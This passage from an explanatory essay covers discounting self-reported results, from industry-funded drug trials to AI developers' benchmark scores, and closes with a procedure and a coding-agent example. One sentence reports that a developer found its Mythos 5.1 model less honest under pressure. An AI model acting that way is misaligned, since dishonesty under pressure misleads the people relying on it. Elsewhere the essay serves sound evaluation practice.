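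The model above also requires an estimate of how much the bias varies from trial to trial, and even a well-measured average gives little information about that. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues complained in 2009 that studies of bias reported only averages. A reader of a single trial should therefore subtract the average bias from its result and widen the margin of error.

Oostrom argues that sponsored results should be discounted substantially. Oostrom roughly estimates that this would lower the approval rate among the 30 drugs in the sample from 77% to 70%, or two fewer drugs, if regulators responded to lower efficacy as past approvals suggest. Prescriptions would fall by 8% to 18%. These estimates assume that nobody already discounts sponsored trials, though some doctors may.

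#### Why AI has no such figure

Nobody has produced an equivalent of the one-third discount for AI scores. Estimating one would take many cases in which a developer and an outsider ran the same version of a model on the same benchmark with the same harness. Those cases are rare, and developers' records usually lack the settings needed to tell whether two tests match.

The closest attempt at an answer is Epoch AI's small comparison of GPQA Diamond scores, in which developers' figures averaged about one point higher than Epoch's own. Epoch treated its own scores as correct, so any fault in its method would look like an error by the developers. For similar multiple-choice tests, a reader could start by assuming an expected bias of 1 point and a standard deviation of perhaps 2. The result would be a poor guide to tests with many steps, where the harness alone can change a score by 30 points or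 more.

A percentage discount is also the wrong form for most AI scores, because they cannot exceed 100%. A developer could not inflate a true score of 80% by 49%, for example, since that would give 119%. It is easier to express the discount in percentage points or as a share of errors.

### Should the funder's name count?

Some people think readers should not discount a result at all because of who funded it. The dispute became heated in September 2012, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. They wrote 27 summaries of imaginary trials of three made-up drugs, according to HealthDay's *Doctors Biased Against Drug Company Research, Study Finds* (2012). The summaries varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health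 (NIH) or no outside source.

The doctors recognized good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. But they were only half as willing to prescribe a drug when its trial was funded by a company as when it was funded by the NIH, and they discounted good company-funded trials as well as bad ones. Kesselheim had hoped they would discount the weak company-funded trials and perhaps not the strong ones.

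The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, responded in an editorial called "Believe the Data". He argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design, its data and the fairness of its reporting, whoever paid for it. He told HealthDay that "rigor eliminates bias". He also thought that doctors should act on solid findings because they owed it to the patients who had volunteered.

A doctor's reply to him on NEJM's blog, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), points out that a trial involves far more decisions than fit in a summary, or even in an eight-page article. A company can choose a weaker comparison drug, replace the main outcome with a more flattering one, or leave its failed trials unpublished. The published trial would still look rigorous because it would be randomized, blinded and large.

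Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, similarly argued that readers can't judge what Drazen called "fairness of results reporting" without the raw data, which they never see. His example was a seven-page article whose faults might take 8,500 pages of company data to uncover. He agreed that volunteers deserve respect, but didn't see why that should make anyone trust the sponsor.

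Later evidence on published drug trials supports the skeptics, because Cochrane found an industry bias that standard checks of trial methods could not explain.

Drazen had a point, though, because the funder's name is a stand-in for what readers can't check and should count for less as they can check more. If a trial was registered in advance, reported every planned outcome and released its data, readers can see most of the ways a sponsor could have slanted it. A reader who corrects for a weak comparison drug and then takes off another third because a company funded the trial is partly counting the same fault twice.

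Readers also can't assume that everyone else has already applied a discount. Two later experiments found no clear reaction to funding.

| Experiment | Doctors | Change in trust when the summary disclosed company funding (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* | 354 French general practitioners | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
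| Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* | 393 Dutch psychiatrists | −0.1 (about −0.5 to 0.3) |

The French study used real trials with favorable conclusions, and its researchers designed it to detect only a large effect. A third version of the summaries also listed the authors' ties to the company. Trust fell by 0.4 points with that version, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

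Kesselheim's doctors may have reacted so much more strongly because, according to NEJM, they knew that the study was about funding disclosure. The French and Dutch doctors did not know what the researchers were testing. The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they don't seem to have applied this belief to the summary they read. People may discount for funding mainly when something reminds them to.

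### Results against the developer's interest

A developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Suppose it would publish an embarrassing finding 30% of the time if the finding were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Publication is then 30 times as likely for a true finding, so a reader who started at even odds should become 97% confident after seeing it published. Anthropic's report that its Mythos 5.1 model was less honest under pressure than recent models deserves this kind of trust.

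A developer may understate even the weaknesses it admits. If it usually reports its better runs, it may also do so when reporting a weakness, so a reported error rate of 10% is good evidence that the true rate is at least about that high.

The reader has to work out which result the developer would have preferred. A low score for last year's model benefits the developer if it makes this year's look better. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer. The same reasoning applies to critics, so a civil rights group's finding that a face-matching system works well would be more persuasive than its finding that the system fails.

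Doctors seem to reason this way already. The Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictional new antipsychotic that either beat an established drug or only equaled it and had worse side effects. Tijdink and colleagues found that the psychiatrists rated the unfavorable version 5.1 out of 10 for credibility and the favorable one 4.3, although the methods were identical. They suggest that the psychiatrists knew journals publish too many positive results. But the gap was the same whether or not a company had paid for the study, so the psychiatrists distrusted favorable results regardless of who funded them.

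### Five reports from one source

Clearview repeated its 100% figure in its marketing, but every mention relied on the same 834 searches, so the repetition added no evidence to the original report.

Separate tests by the same developer also add less than they seem to, because they can share a bias. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a score of 90, and the reader has the same expectations as in the first example. If each test had its own independent bias, averaging would cancel much of that bias, and the estimate would rise to 86.2 with a standard deviation of 1.7. If all five used the same set-up that inflated scores, averaging would reduce only the random error, and the estimate would stay at 84.2 with a standard deviation of 3.1.

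Yes-or-no claims can mislead even more. Five independent favorable reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, would multiply the odds by about 10 and raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%. If the same decisions by the developer produced all five, confidence should rise only to about 61%, the same as after one report.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated each study's biases as independent, although studies in the same field probably share some. They recognised this and concluded that they should have discounted the results further. Outside tests can also share biases, for instance if three firms all use the harness that the developer recommends. One test with a different set-up and a different funder is often more useful than several more of the same kind.

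### A procedure for discounting

The following steps take a few minutes for a rough answer.

1. Before looking at the score, write down what you would expect from such a product and how unsure you are. Outside tests of similar products are the best basis.
2. Check whether the test could have given a bad result on the question you care about. If it couldn't, ignore the number and keep your earlier estimate.
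3. List the faults in the report. For each one, ask how many points it could have added to a product no better than you expected. Mark a range that is twice as likely to contain the answer as not. The middle of the range is the expected bias, and half its width is the standard deviation.
4. Add up the expected biases. Square the standard deviations, add those, and take the square root. If two faults come from the same decision, treat them as one.
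5. Combine the corrected score with your earlier expectation, using the formula at the start of the section.
6. Check whether your decision would change anywhere within the remaining uncertainty. If it would, look for an outside test or run your own.

The ranges in the third step should not depend on the score itself. A reader who assumes a test is badly biased because its result is surprisingly high counts the surprise twice, since the fifth step already allows for it.

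Faults affect the estimate in different ways.

| What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The best of a known number of similar runs | Raise the expected bias by the calculated amount |
| Test cases from the same source as the training data | Raise the expected bias and widen the uncertainty |
| Settings that are missing or differ from the reader's own | Widen the uncertainty |
| A maker that could block or edit the report | Raise the expected bias and widen the uncertainty |
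| Rivals' scores copied from other reports | Widen the uncertainty about the lead, but not about the product's own score |
| No false positive rate, when the reader needs one | Don't use the number |
| A version that isn't on sale, and no result that links it to the one that is | Don't use the number |
| A plan registered in advance and every run published | Lower the expected bias and narrow the uncertainty |

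Suppose a software company is considering an AI coding agent whose developer reports that it solved 80% of 500 tasks. The standard error is 1.8 points. The company had expected about 60%, give or take 10 points, based on outside tests of similar agents.

The 80% score was the best of ten runs, according to the report. If the runs differed only by chance, reporting the best one added about 3 points. The developer's harness has tools that the company won't use. These might have added 0 to 12 points, so the expected bias is 6 points and the standard deviation is 6. Some tasks are old enough to be in the training data, which might have added 0 to 6 points, so the expected bias is 3 points, give or take 3.

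The total expected bias is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 points, which lowers the score to 68%. The standard deviation is √(6² + 3² + 1.8²), or 6.9 points. Combining this with the earlier expectation of 60% gives an estimate of about 65%, give or take 6 points.

If the agent would pay for itself at a 50% success rate, the company can buy it without further testing. If the company needs 75%, the chance that the agent is good enough is only about one in twenty. If it needs 65%, the odds are roughly even, and the company should try the agent on its own work. A fair test on 100 of its own tasks would have a standard error of about 5 points and none of the three biases, so the company should give it about twice as much weight as the developer's test on 500.
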